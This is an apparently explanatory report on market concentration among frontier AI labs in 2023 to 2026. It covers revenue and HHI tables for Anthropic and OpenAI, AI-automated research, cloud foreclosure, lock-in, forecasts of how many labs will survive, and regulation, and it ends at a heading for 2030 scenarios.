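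The objection about delay is convincing for most customers, who can manage with a slightly older model. It is much less convincing at the frontier, where Goldstein and Salib count only three or four companies. Some customers also pay a lot for the best model. Sacra lists Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at five times the price of its Sonnet 5.5, though Fable presumably costs more to run as well. Building virtual environments is also a fixed cost, so the shift away from user data weakens the case for tipping, but economies of scale remain.

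Anthropic's costs rose faster than its sales in the third quarter, when it needed capacity quickly. This is another reason to doubt that one lab could supply everyone most cheaply, because a lab that served the whole world would need far more chips and could push up their price.

The evidence therefore fits a natural oligopoly at the frontier, where costs leave room for only a few labs, with a larger and more competitive group behind them. Goldstein and Salib would advise governments to leave even this oligopoly alone for now, because some market power gives companies a reason to innovate. Their judgement concerns prices and quality, not safety.

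### AI that speeds up AI research

A lead could become harder to close if the best models do much of the work of building the next ones. Suppose a leader is six months ahead. If its models speed up its research by 50 percent and the follower's models give only a 25 percent boost, the lead grows to nine months after one year, measured at the old pace of research.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a way to track how much of AI development is automated. The company took about 15,000 development tasks from its records for July 2026 and had Claude study how staff and AI carried them out. A separate Claude model then graded each kind of task for automation. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude was leading about 26 percent of the work by August, up from less than 1 percent in February. It did none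 of the work with full autonomy.

Claude was in effect grading itself, and the share of tasks it leads doesn't measure how much research has sped up. METR and Anthropic's own researchers remained very uncertain about how to interpret the evidence. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research used only about 12 percent of Anthropic's research computing in one week of July.

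Followers can share in the gains because labs sell their models, which competitors can use to write code. But a lab has its newest models to itself until it releases them, and the three unreleased models in Kaplan's charts suggest that this head start can last for months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as saying that using AI to improve AI is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. If the company is right, a frontier lab cannot safely hold down its research spending while its rivals increase theirs.

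Automation would also change what a new lab needs. Hiring a few hundred excellent researchers is hard, and money alone isn't always enough. If AI does more of the research, a newcomer can replace scarce researchers with rented computing power, though an established lab with more computing power can do the same on a larger scale.

### Control of chips and cloud computing

Frontier labs depend on suppliers that are often their competitors. Nearly half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft. Sacra reports that Google has a hosting commitment with Anthropic of at least $121.3 billion. Anthropic also rents a data centre for $1.25 billion a month from SpaceX, which has its own frontier lab. Either side can end that contract on 90 days' notice, according to CNBC's reading of SpaceX's prospectus, cited in Your AI Reference (2026).

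Such a supplier might try foreclosure, which means refusing to supply a rival or charging it so much that it can't compete. Suppose a cloud company sells a lab $20 billion of computing a year and earns a 30 percent margin, or $6 billion. If it cut the lab off, the lab would lose $40 billion of sales, and the cloud company's own AI division would earn a 50 percent margin on any of those sales it won. If it won a quarter of them, it would gain $5 billion and lose $6 billion. Foreclosure would be profitable only if it won more than 30 percent.

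A supplier that owns shares in the lab has more to lose. The lab might also find computing power elsewhere, in which case the supplier would lose a customer and gain very little. This is more likely with Anthropic, which uses several suppliers. Vertical integration can even add competition among suppliers. Goldstein and Salib note that Google gave NVIDIA a new rival by designing its own AI chips.

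Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing, and that the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half. A well-funded newcomer could therefore try to outbid other users for chips without depending on a rival. Epoch AI thinks the top labs may take a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on how many chips the world produces. Long contracts like Anthropic's could then keep newcomers out even if no supplier refused to serve them, because established labs would already have reserved most of the capacity.

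## Market data on frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue during 2026, but it was already one of the leading labs, and the two together have taken a growing share of AI start-ups' revenue.

### Revenue and the change of leader

Labs usually announce a run rate, which is recent revenue converted into a yearly amount. Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying its usage fees for the past 28 days by 13 and adding 12 times its monthly subscription fees (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate*). A fast-growing company's run rate is therefore well above its revenue for the past year.

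Anthropic's revenue run rate rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). OpenAI's run rate tripled in a year, from $13 billion to over $40 billion in August 2026. The two labs' combined run rate tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Anthropic's run rate reached about $81 billion on 31 October. OpenAI's was approaching $50 billion at the end of September, and the company expected it to reach at least $70 billion by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'* (Dina, 2026).

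Quarterly revenue gives a better comparison because it covers the same months for both companies. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI told investors its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion. The table's figures for OpenAI's earlier quarters are estimates based on reported growth rates, including the 18 percent reported for the second quarter in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026). Anthropic's figures come from its filing, except the one for the first quarter of 2026, which comes from documents described by Fortune (2026).

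| Quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's share of the two | HHI for the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $1.4 billion | about $3.4 billion | 29% | 5,900 |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7 billion | about $5.7 billion | 45% | 5,050 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | about $6.7 billion | 63% | 5,350 |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion | 63% | 5,350 |

Part of Anthropic's lead comes from accounting. The newsletter *31 June 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic counts sales before deducting payments to its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts them after. Some investors who tried to put the two on the same basis reportedly estimated OpenAI's September run rate at about $70 billion, which would make the labs almost level. That number is doubtful, since Dina also cites a report that traced it to a single investor's estimate. Anthropic's lead is therefore less certain than the table suggests. Anthropic has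 clearly caught up, though, because a year earlier OpenAI was earning about two and a half times as much.

Economists would call a leader entrenched if competitors could not displace it even with a better product. OpenAI clearly was not entrenched in that sense, because Anthropic passed it in revenue even though OpenAI's own revenue nearly tripled. Anthropic captured about 70 percent of the growth in the two labs' combined revenue. You and Bye suggest that much of 2026's growth came from coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with little supervision, which became good enough for wide use in late 2025. OpenAI's lead with existing customers did not secure this new spending.

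The change of leader is much weaker evidence that a new company could break in. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it had been among the leading labs since 2023. MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue* reports a count by the technology news company The Information, in which 34 AI start-ups had nearly $80 billion in combined yearly sales. Anthropic and OpenAI had about 89 percent of the total, up 4.5 percentage points in six months. The count leaves out Google and Microsoft, so it compares the two labs only with other start-ups.

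#### Business and consumer sales

The two labs' shares of business sales shifted between the second and third quarters of 2026, although their overall shares look unchanged. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that the company's business revenue had doubled in the quarter, that consumer revenue had grown 20 percent and that each was now half of the total. That implies business revenue of about $2.5 billion in the second quarter and $5 billion in the third. InterCapital, an investment firm, estimates that businesses account for about 85 percent of Anthropic's revenue. If that percentage held steady, OpenAI's share of the two labs' combined business sales rose from about 20 to 26 percent.

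Separate HHIs for business and consumer sales are also higher than the combined one. For the two labs alone, the index is about 6,200 in business sales, where Anthropic leads, and about 5,500 in consumer sales, where OpenAI leads. These figures are rough because the 85 percent dates from the spring, but they show that two labs can look more evenly matched overall than they are in the separate markets where customers choose between them.

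### The HHI under different market boundaries

The HHI for two firms is always at least 5,000, so the index in the table above mostly reflects the decision to count only two. Google is hard to add because its AI model revenue is difficult to separate from its other cloud revenue. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives $30.71 billion for all of Google Cloud in the third quarter, which includes storage, databases and computing that Google sells to Anthropic. If all of this counted as AI model revenue, Google would have 53 percent of a three-firm market and the HHI would be about 4,000. Gemini, Google's family of models, certainly earned much less than $30.71 billion.

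The next table assumes that Gemini earns either $5 billion or $10 billion a quarter and that ten smaller labs earn $500 million each. For the widest market, it uses an estimate by the research company Exponential View, cited by You and Bye, that all generative AI sales are approaching $200 billion a year, or roughly $50 billion a quarter.

| Market in Q3 2026 | HHI |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 5,350 |
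| Plus Google at $5 billion | 4,050 |
| Plus Google at $5 billion and ten smaller labs | 3,050 |
| Plus Google at $10 billion and ten smaller labs | 2,800 |
| All generative AI, with the rest split among many small companies | 1,550 |
| All generative AI, with Google at $10 billion | 1,950 |

If the market includes only companies that sell their own models, its index is far above the official threshold of 1,800 on any of these assumptions. The index comes close to the threshold only if the market also includes applications, and that figure is probably too low because it counts some money twice. When a programmer pays Cursor, which sells a coding tool, and Cursor pays Anthropic for the underlying model, both payments count as revenue. Akimitsu's figure of 1,150, based on usage at OpenRouter, is lower still.

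The right market boundary depends on what the buyer needs. A company that wants a model to sort its email has dozens of suppliers, but one that wants the best available coding agent has perhaps three. The narrow market is the relevant one for a common rule on frontier development, and its HHI is around 3,000 or more unless Google earns a lot from Gemini. The index also counts Google and Anthropic as fully separate, although Google's parent company owns a large stake in Anthropic.

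Revenue figures leave out most people who use AI without paying. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Friar, and Google's chief executive says the Gemini app has reached 1 billion users. By number of users, Google is a close competitor to OpenAI, and Anthropic is much smaller than either.

### How far behind the followers are

The number of labs counted as near the frontier can rise or fall depending on whether they are compared with a fixed model or with the best models at the time. In March 2023, OpenAI was alone at the frontier with GPT-4. Korinek and Vipra counted 16 labs that had passed the original GPT-4 by late 2024, but most of them were well behind the best models by then. In 2026, Goldstein and Salib counted three or four companies at the frontier itself.

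Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls the frontier a two-horse race between Anthropic and OpenAI. In November 2026 their best public models were tied at about 174 on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests into one score. But Parekh set out to compare those two labs, so we can't infer from the tie how far Google was from them.

Open-weight models offer another way to measure the distance to the frontier, because anyone can test them. Epoch AI's *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024) found that open models trailed the best closed models by 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. In October 2025, Epoch AI used its capability index to estimate an average delay of about three months. Goldstein and Salib's figure is about six months. The three estimates use different methods, so they don't establish a trend.

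OpenAI has published new data on its models' perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. By Parekh's reading of OpenAI's chart, perplexity improved about fifteen times as fast in 2026 as over the previous three years. If so, a six-month delay in 2026 covers about as much improvement as seven and a half years at the earlier pace.

Fifteen is probably too high as a measure of overall progress. Perplexity doesn't measure what a model gains from working through a problem before answering, which was a large part of the improvement in 2024 and 2025. But comparing public models understates the distance to the leaders, since OpenAI's chart includes an unreleased model that is better than anything the company sells.

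### Entrants and exits

Several companies have entered the market behind the leaders. Mistral, based in Paris, released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October 2026 (The Next Web, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo (The Rundown AI, *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, 2026). On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 percent. If that is the cost per attempt, Claude costs nearly eight times as much as Ergo per completed task. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, did better than Ergo on two coding tests.

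Ergo and Large 4 make the group behind the frontier more crowded, but neither seems to add a lab at the frontier. We would expect this if imitation keeps getting cheaper while the frontier gets more expensive. Their importance may also be out of proportion to their revenue. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of more than 150,000 published adaptations of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers pays no lab for it, so a revenue-based HHI will overstate how concentrated the use of AI is.

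The supply of open-weight models depends on company decisions that can be reversed. Meta released the weights of its Llama models through 2025, but in April 2026 it introduced Muse Spark without downloadable weights. OpenAI has added open-weight models while keeping its best ones closed. Chinese labs, Mistral and now Amazon supply open-weight models in Meta's place. If a few of them also withheld their weights, open-weight models could take longer to match closed ones, even if the underlying knowledge spread as quickly as before.

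Most frontier AI developers that exited the market were absorbed by other companies. Databricks, a data company, bought the model developer MosaicML in July 2023. In 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection, Amazon hired the leaders of Adept, and Google hired back the founders of Character.AI. Elon Musk's xAI is now part of SpaceX. None of these five went bankrupt. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI continued as companies, so statistics on business closures would not include their departure from frontier development.

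The xAI merger left the number of frontier developers unchanged and gave one of them a richer owner. The other four absorptions moved talent into large companies, and at least Microsoft, Amazon and Google now develop their own models. Counting company names would therefore exaggerate the loss of competition. But the pattern suggests that small labs without a large backer have struggled to keep up.

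### Prices

Prices have fallen throughout the period, after the 92 percent cut by OpenAI that Korinek and Vipra recorded. The OECD also finds that model prices have declined and that labs have repeatedly contested the technical lead. However, it expects the risks to competition to grow because so few companies control computing, data and skills. In 2026 OpenAI cut prices aggressively to regain ground from Anthropic.

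List prices don't always show the full change in what customers pay. Labs charge by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. Anthropic had planned to raise the price of Claude Sonnet 5 from $2 to $3 per million input tokens in September 2026 but cancelled the increase, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. However, its newer models divide the same text into about 30 percent more tokens, so a document at $2 per million tokens costs about as much as it would at $2.60 if the text were divided the old way.

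A task can also become more expensive while each token becomes cheaper. Exponential View's *The State of the AI Economy* reports that an agent uses 1,200 times as much computing as a chat. If the price of computing fell by 90 percent and a customer replaced each chat with an agent, the bill would still be 120 times as high. The customer would be getting a different service, so no single price index for AI is very satisfactory.

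The same research estimates that a 10 percent cut in token prices raises usage by 12 to 18 percent. A market-wide cut of that size would therefore raise total revenue by about 1 to 6 percent (0.9 × 1.12 = 1.008 and 0.9 × 1.18 = 1.062), though not necessarily profit, because the extra usage needs extra chips. A single lab has more to gain from a cut than the market as a whole, since it also wins customers from other labs.

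Margins are well above what these estimates would allow if the labs sold identical products. Syverson's formula divides the HHI by the price sensitivity of demand. Even if Anthropic and OpenAI were the only sellers, it would give a margin of at most 45 percent (0.535 ÷ 1.2). Anthropic's margin was roughly 80 percent in the first half of 2026.

Parekh notes that Anthropic's and OpenAI's top models have the same list price. Strong competition could produce this, because neither lab can charge more than the other for an equally good model, but prices could also match because both labs prefer not to start a price war. With margins this large, matching prices are not good evidence that competition has pushed prices down to cost.

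Consumers seem to be getting good value from generative AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that Americans' consumer surplus from it, the value they get beyond what they pay, had reached $172 billion a year by early 2026. That is about as much as the whole industry's expected revenue for the year. Free access to chatbots would explain much of the surplus.

### Switching and lock-in

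Large customers often buy from several labs at once. Cursor, for example, bought from both Anthropic and OpenAI. The AI Corner's *A Single Foundation, Every Floor* reports that investors believed Cursor was one of two customers that together supplied about 30 percent of Anthropic's run rate in mid-2025. Anthropic has since become less dependent on its largest customers. According to Sacra, the top five together provided about 25 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none provided more than 10 percent.

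Switching between labs may become easier as they sell through the same cloud companies. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft used to restrict where OpenAI could sell its models, and Friar said that Anthropic's success had shown the value of selling through other clouds. A business that can buy both Claude and GPT models from its existing cloud supplier doesn't need a new contract or security review to try the other lab's models.

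Anthropic's customers have also stayed and spent more. Sacra puts its net revenue retention at about 900 percent, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. This is weak evidence of loyalty, because a customer that raised its total AI spending twentyfold and moved half of it to OpenAI would still spend ten times as much with Anthropic.

Xu and colleagues model how a customer could become locked in without any contract. In the first period, an established developer sets a fee for its model and decides how much information and tooling to publish. An application company then adapts the model for its own users and gets better at this with practice. In the second period, a rival offers a model, and the company compares the cost of adapting each.

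For example, a company might spend $10 million adapting an unfamiliar model but only $4 million adapting the one it already uses, because it has experience with it. A rival developer then needs an advantage worth $6 million to win the contract. Published tools that also work with the rival's model might reduce its adaptation cost to $7 million, and the advantage it needs to $3 million. Openness therefore helps the established developer gain users now but makes it easier for the rival to take them later.

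The best strategy for the developer depends on how much customers learn from using its model:

- If they learn little, it charges a high fee, publishes everything and accepts that the customer will leave.
- If they learn more, it keeps the high fee but publishes less, which makes the rival's model harder to adopt.
- If they learn a great deal, it charges a low fee and publishes somewhat more, because heavy use now will keep the customer later.

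OpenAI's price cuts in 2026 might show that labs have little pricing power, or they might be part of a low-fee strategy to attract customers who will later find it costly to leave. If they are part of such a strategy, prices should rise once customers have built their products around one model. If labs have little pricing power, prices should stay low.

In the model, a rule that forces developers to publish everything can also raise prices, because customers can become so hard to keep that the developer gives up its low-fee strategy. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap when the higher prices do more harm than the easier switching does good. The trap can disappear if customers can transfer their experience to another lab's model. Cursor's use of several AI models suggests that some experience does transfer in coding, but a theoretical model with a single application company can't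 show how common this is.

### Where AI researchers work

Experienced researchers carry knowledge between companies, so their moves affect how quickly lagging companies catch up. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades by linking publication records to Census data on employers and employees. The top 1 percent of publishing scientists in industry now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, up from about $300,000 more in 2001.

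As the pay gap widened, researchers increasingly went to large, established companies. Those who moved from universities to industry published less and patented more. Both changes could slow knowledge diffusion, because rivals can learn from published papers but can't freely use patented or secret methods. In Akcigit and Ates's model, slower knowledge diffusion best explained rising markups. A new lab also has to match large companies' salaries before it has any revenue.

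However, the pay comparison is between industry and universities, so it doesn't show that frontier labs are taking researchers from smaller competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic were themselves start-ups that recruited from larger organisations. Companies now publish less, which may have slowed diffusion, but open-weight models have stayed within months of the frontier. Followers must therefore be learning in other ways, for instance by hiring from rivals or studying the models those rivals sell.

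### What fast growth can hide

When a market more than triples in a year, a lab can grow without taking customers from another lab and can lose customers without shrinking. The most important tests of lock-in, such as whether a business leaves when a rival's model is better or its supplier raises prices, will be much clearer once growth in total spending slows. That slowdown may already be starting. Anthropic's growth fell from more than 140 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 47 percent in the third, and Ehsan notes that the company warns in its filing of a further and possibly sharp slowdown.

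You and Bye describe two possible interpretations of the boom. Coding agents might have caused a single burst of growth, as ChatGPT did when OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023 and then only threefold in 2024. Or each advance might open another large market. After a single burst, the labs would be competing over existing customers quite soon, whereas repeated bursts would keep giving followers a chance to do what Anthropic did.

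One change of leader is also very little evidence for estimating how often the lead changes. If changes happen at random at a constant average rate, seeing one in four years is statistically compatible with a rate anywhere from one every nine months to one every 150 years or so. More detailed revenue data would not narrow that range, which is wide because only one change has been observed.

Few labs have run out of money and had to leave the market. Anthropic went public in November 2026 and was soon worth about $1.2 trillion, and OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. While investors are willing to pay this much, the number of labs can remain higher than the entry formula would allow. Autor and colleagues had thirty years of census data on American retail, including several recessions, whereas frontier AI has not yet been through a recession.

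## Forecasts of how many frontier labs will survive

Published forecasts range from a single dominant lab to dozens of suppliers selling at close to cost. Much of the disagreement is about how the cost of building a frontier model will change as AI improves. The market data are too recent to settle this, so forecasters also look to older industries, and their forecasts depend heavily on which industries they pick.

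### One winner

Some people expect AI systems to take over most or all AI research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the resulting forecast the "dominance doctrine". A lab's progress would then depend only on how good its best systems are at research, so the lab with the best systems would improve fastest and its lead would keep growing. The first developer of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, could then dominate everyone else economically and militarily. The doctrine also assumes that the developer can keep such a system under control.

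INET's *Neural Network Effects*, a summary of Korinek and Vipra's research, treats this feedback as one of several forces that could tip the market, alongside user data and customers' reluctance to switch.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same premise. In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that if AI models can build AI models, that ability might spread through the whole economy until no company had a lasting advantage over any other.

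Which of the two happens depends on what remains scarce. A newcomer that mainly lacks skilled researchers could catch up, but not if the leader can still run far more experiments or keeps its best models to itself. Evidence is limited because AI still leads only a minority of the development work, even at Anthropic.

### Three to five labs

Amodei's main forecast is that AI will have "three, maybe four" players, as cloud computing does. A challenger would need perhaps $100 billion and a lot of expertise, and its entry would reduce the profits that attracted it. Amodei doesn't expect a monopoly because AI lacks the network effects that built Facebook. He also expects margins to stay above zero, because a few firms rarely compete them away entirely and models differ from one another more than cloud services do.

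The French lab Mistral expected something similar. In a leaked 2023 memo, quoted in tmychow's *The Intelligence Consolidation*, it wrote that "an oligopoly is shaping up". Both companies benefit if investors expect an oligopoly with room for them, so neither is a neutral source.

Amodei also explained why a lab can lose money even when its models are profitable. Suppose a model cost $1 billion to train last year, and this year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run. Over its life it makes a profit of $2 billion. But if the lab spends $10 billion this year on training the next model, it loses $7 billion for the year. Amodei expects training budgets to level off eventually, because computing can't triple every year in an economy that grows by 10 or 20 percent.

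That would end the losses, but it would also weaken the case for only three or four labs. By the square-root entry formula, a market that keeps growing after fixed costs level off has room for more firms. Amodei's number would then hold only if something besides cost kept newcomers out, such as expertise that money can't quickly buy.

Labs could also drop out through bad luck. Even a lab with an excellent model could fail if its customers arrived a year late, because labs order computing a year or two before they know how much they can sell. In Amodei's example, a lab orders $1 trillion a year of computing because it expects revenue to reach $1 trillion. If revenue reaches only $800 billion, the lab goes bankrupt.

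Opinions about how many labs are in contention today also keep changing. In mid-2026, *The Warring States Period* argued that new models from SpaceX and Meta had turned an apparent two-horse race into a fluid oligopoly of five American labs. By November, Parekh was again calling it a two-horse race. CSET's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* predicts that competition will weaken over time because established companies control the computing power, data and distribution that new entrants need.

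### Many suppliers near cost

Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, expects the market to end up like the electricity grid, with several suppliers, prices close to cost and most of the value going to users. The main evidence is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that matched OpenAI's o1 in January 2025 at a reported training cost of under $6 million. Grogan adds that training data come mostly from the public internet and that a customer can replace one lab's model with another's in an afternoon. Grogan also argues that high costs never protected the labs from competition, and that cloud companies invested in the labs, got the money back as payments for computing, and used the spending to justify ever higher valuations.

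Parts of this forecast have already failed. Grogan wrote in March 2026 that public investors would reprice the labs on fundamentals, but Anthropic was worth about $1.2 trillion soon after its listing in November. Its revenue had more than tripled between the first and third quarters, at higher margins than any electricity supplier could expect. Grogan also wrote that Meta's commitment to open weights was undiminished, but a month later Meta released Muse Spark without open weights. DeepSeek's $6 million figure excludes earlier experiments, which account for most of a frontier lab's research spending.

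The forecast fits the group behind the frontier much better. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 47 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 percent over the same period. Eight developers offered the best performance available at some price, up from two about three years earlier, and developers usually kept that position for only a few months. This measure includes cheap models as well as the most capable ones, so it doesn't mean there were eight frontier labs.

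Followers have also come very close to the top. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that in October Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both scored 53. Only Claude Opus 5.5, which cost twice as much as Kimi, scored higher. Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models within weeks.

Goldstein and Salib describe a future in which labs have huge revenues, very thin margins and no monopoly power, though they offer it as an illustration, not a prediction. *Dream machine* (2026) tentatively predicts that by 2031 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google will no longer dominate as they did in May 2026, and that the leader may be a company few people have heard of. Its author expects the market to resemble cloud computing in 2024. But three companies already had 74 percent of the cloud computing market in 2023, according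 to the OECD, and Amodei used the same comparison to argue that a few labs would remain in the lead.

### The reference-class problem

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster uses to judge a new one. The American economy as a whole is a poor reference class for frontier AI. In Autor and colleagues' data, the four largest firms' average share of sales in manufacturing industries rose by 5 percentage points in thirty years. With ten equal labs, the top four would have 40 percent of sales, and with four labs they would have 100 percent. That 60-point difference is twelve times the rise in manufacturing, so knowing the national trend hardly helps a forecaster predict how many labs will survive.

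Most of the industries in that average were also mature. Jovanovic and Tse (2007), in *Creative Destruction in Industries*, note that most industries go through a shakeout, in which the number of producers falls while output generally keeps rising. So frontier AI could lose most of its labs without any fall in demand.

#### Cars, tyres and televisions

Klepper, in *Entry and Entrants in Innovative New Industries*, traced every American producer in several young industries:

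| Industry | Peak number of producers | Number after the shakeout | Leading firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 272, around 1909 | 9 | Three had over 80% of sales in 1930 |
| Tyres | 278, around 1922 | 43 | Four had over 70% of sales in 1930 |
| Televisions | 105, around 1949 | 21 | RCA, Zenith and GE |

Three car makers thus took about two decades after the peak to dominate the industry. The number of active producers was still falling fast in the 1920s, halving from 88 to 44 in six years, according to EBSCO. The number of personal computer firms built up similarly, peaking at 286 in 1987, according to the Open University's *Live fast, die young*.

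Klepper attributes shakeouts to the advantage of growing early. A large firm can spread the cost of an improvement over more sales, so it makes more improvements, which win it more sales. Eventually no newcomer can compete. Of the 105 firms that entered the tyre industry between 1901 and 1911, about 10 percent became leaders, compared with about 1 percent of the 406 that entered between 1912 and 1925. Almost no firms entered for more than fifty years after 1925.

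Late entrants succeeded in cars and semiconductors, where many of the later leaders were spinoffs, founded by people who had left an existing producer. Klepper thinks employees leave when their managers fail to recognise a good idea. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, fits this pattern well. The next serious challenger may therefore come from inside one of today's labs, and a count of start-ups would give little warning of it.

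These histories probably exaggerate what usually happens, because Klepper chose them as extreme cases. Lasers are the exception, because different uses needed different kinds of laser, as with Sutton's flow meters. Frontier AI is closer to cars in this respect, but it has never had hundreds of producers at once. tmychow counts dozens of frontier labs that have risen and fallen in three years, so a smaller and faster shakeout may already be well under way.

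#### Memory chips and large airliners

Memory chips and large airliners are closer to frontier AI in cost, because each new generation requires huge spending before the first sale. Roughly twenty companies made DRAM, the main memory chip in computers, in the mid-1990s. Germany's Qimonda failed in 2009 and Japan's Elpida in 2012, and by 2013 Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron had nearly the whole market. In the 1970s, Western airlines could buy large jets from Boeing, McDonnell Douglas, Lockheed and Airbus. Lockheed left the market in the early 1980s and Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997, leaving only Boeing and Airbus.

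The memory chip and airliner industries each took about two decades to narrow, and neither ended with a single firm. Firms backed by the Chinese state have since entered both, CXMT in memory and COMAC in airliners. COMAC's first large jet entered commercial service about 15 years after the company was founded. A government may therefore back a new entrant in a market that private investors have long abandoned.

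Frontier labs release new models every few months, so their market could narrow much faster and change leaders more often as it narrows.

#### How a shakeout ends

Beraja and Buera (2025), in *The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries*, model the whole process. Newcomers start small, with high costs, and each has some chance of a breakthrough that makes it large. Small firms enter as long as:

yearly profit while small + (yearly chance of becoming large × value of a large firm) ≥ 0

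Suppose a small lab loses $5 billion a year and has a one-in-five chance each year of becoming large. If a fifth large lab would be worth $30 billion, that chance is worth $6 billion a year, which is more than the annual loss, so someone will try. Nobody will try to become the sixth if it would be worth only $20 billion, because the chance is then worth $4 billion a year. The market ends up with five large labs, and any remaining small ones either succeed or give up.

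In this model, a bigger difference in scale between large and small firms leads to a sharper shakeout. Beraja and Buera sorted American venture-backed firms into 155 digital and AI industries. In the median industry, large firms were 40 times the size of small ones, compared with 33 times in the car industry at its peak. The number of firms had peaked only recently in almost every industry, which suggests that most of the shakeout is still to come. But few of these firms train frontier models, so the result is more informative about AI start-ups in general than about frontier labs.

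### The causes of declining dynamism, applied to AI

The research on declining dynamism is more useful for its findings about causes than for its averages. The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections.

| Cause | Strength in frontier AI | Effect on the number of labs | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economies of scale | Much stronger than in most industries | Fewer at the frontier | High |
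| Intangible capital | Much stronger, though rivals can study a model and some developers give theirs away | Fewer at the frontier | Moderate |
| Slow knowledge diffusion | Weaker, since followers catch up in months | More just behind the frontier, unclear at the frontier itself | Moderate |
| Regulation | Weak so far | Slightly fewer, depending on future rules | Low |
| Slow workforce growth | Negligible, since Anthropic had only about 2,500 staff in early 2026 | None | High |

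Scale and diffusion matter most, and because they have opposite effects on concentration, a few frontier labs can coexist with many followers.

Investors may also keep more labs alive than costs alone would allow. tmychow lists seven AI labs backed by the venture firm Sequoia Capital, including OpenAI, xAI and SSI. An investor who can't tell which lab will win has a reason to fund several. If one lab pulled clearly ahead, the others could lose their funding suddenly.

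### AI rules as a barrier to entry

The cost of safety rules alone would do little to reduce the number of frontier labs. Suppose tests, audits and reports cost every developer $50 million a year. That would be about 0.15 percent of Anthropic's annual spending at its rate in the first half of 2026, but about 12 percent of what MiniMax spent in 2025. Such costs would mostly hurt the followers. Lawmakers can avoid much of this harm by exempting smaller companies. California's SB 53, for instance, places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

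Critics charge that large labs support safety rules to protect their profits. The OECD warns that dominant companies could shape AI regulation through lobbying, and Macedoni and Weinberger's lobbying data from other industries make that plausible. The charge is most convincing for rules that some competitors couldn't meet however much they spent. A lab that runs its model on its own computers can withdraw the model if it proves dangerous, but the developer of an open-weight model can't recall the copies people have downloaded. A duty to withdraw dangerous models would therefore remove some of the large labs' cheapest competitors. The rule might still be a good one if the danger is serious enough, whatever the companies' motives for supporting it.

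Export controls have less predictable effects. Grogan points out that American limits on chip sales to China restrict the hardware but not the open-weight models that Chinese labs release worldwide. The limits raise those labs' costs, so fewer may be able to keep up, but they also give the Chinese government a reason to finance a lab even if it is unprofitable. The score of Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that the controls had not pushed the best Chinese lab far behind by October 2026.

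A government can also act against a single lab. In February 2026 the United States designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November that an appeals court had upheld the designation, although a California court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional. Grogan argues that in national security the state decides who may sell, and that SpaceX, which owns xAI, already has the contracts and clearances it needs.

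Anthropic's revenue still grew fast during the dispute. Losing the government as a customer was not enough to drive a leading lab out of business, but it could be for a lab that relies on defence work.

### Three scenarios for 2030

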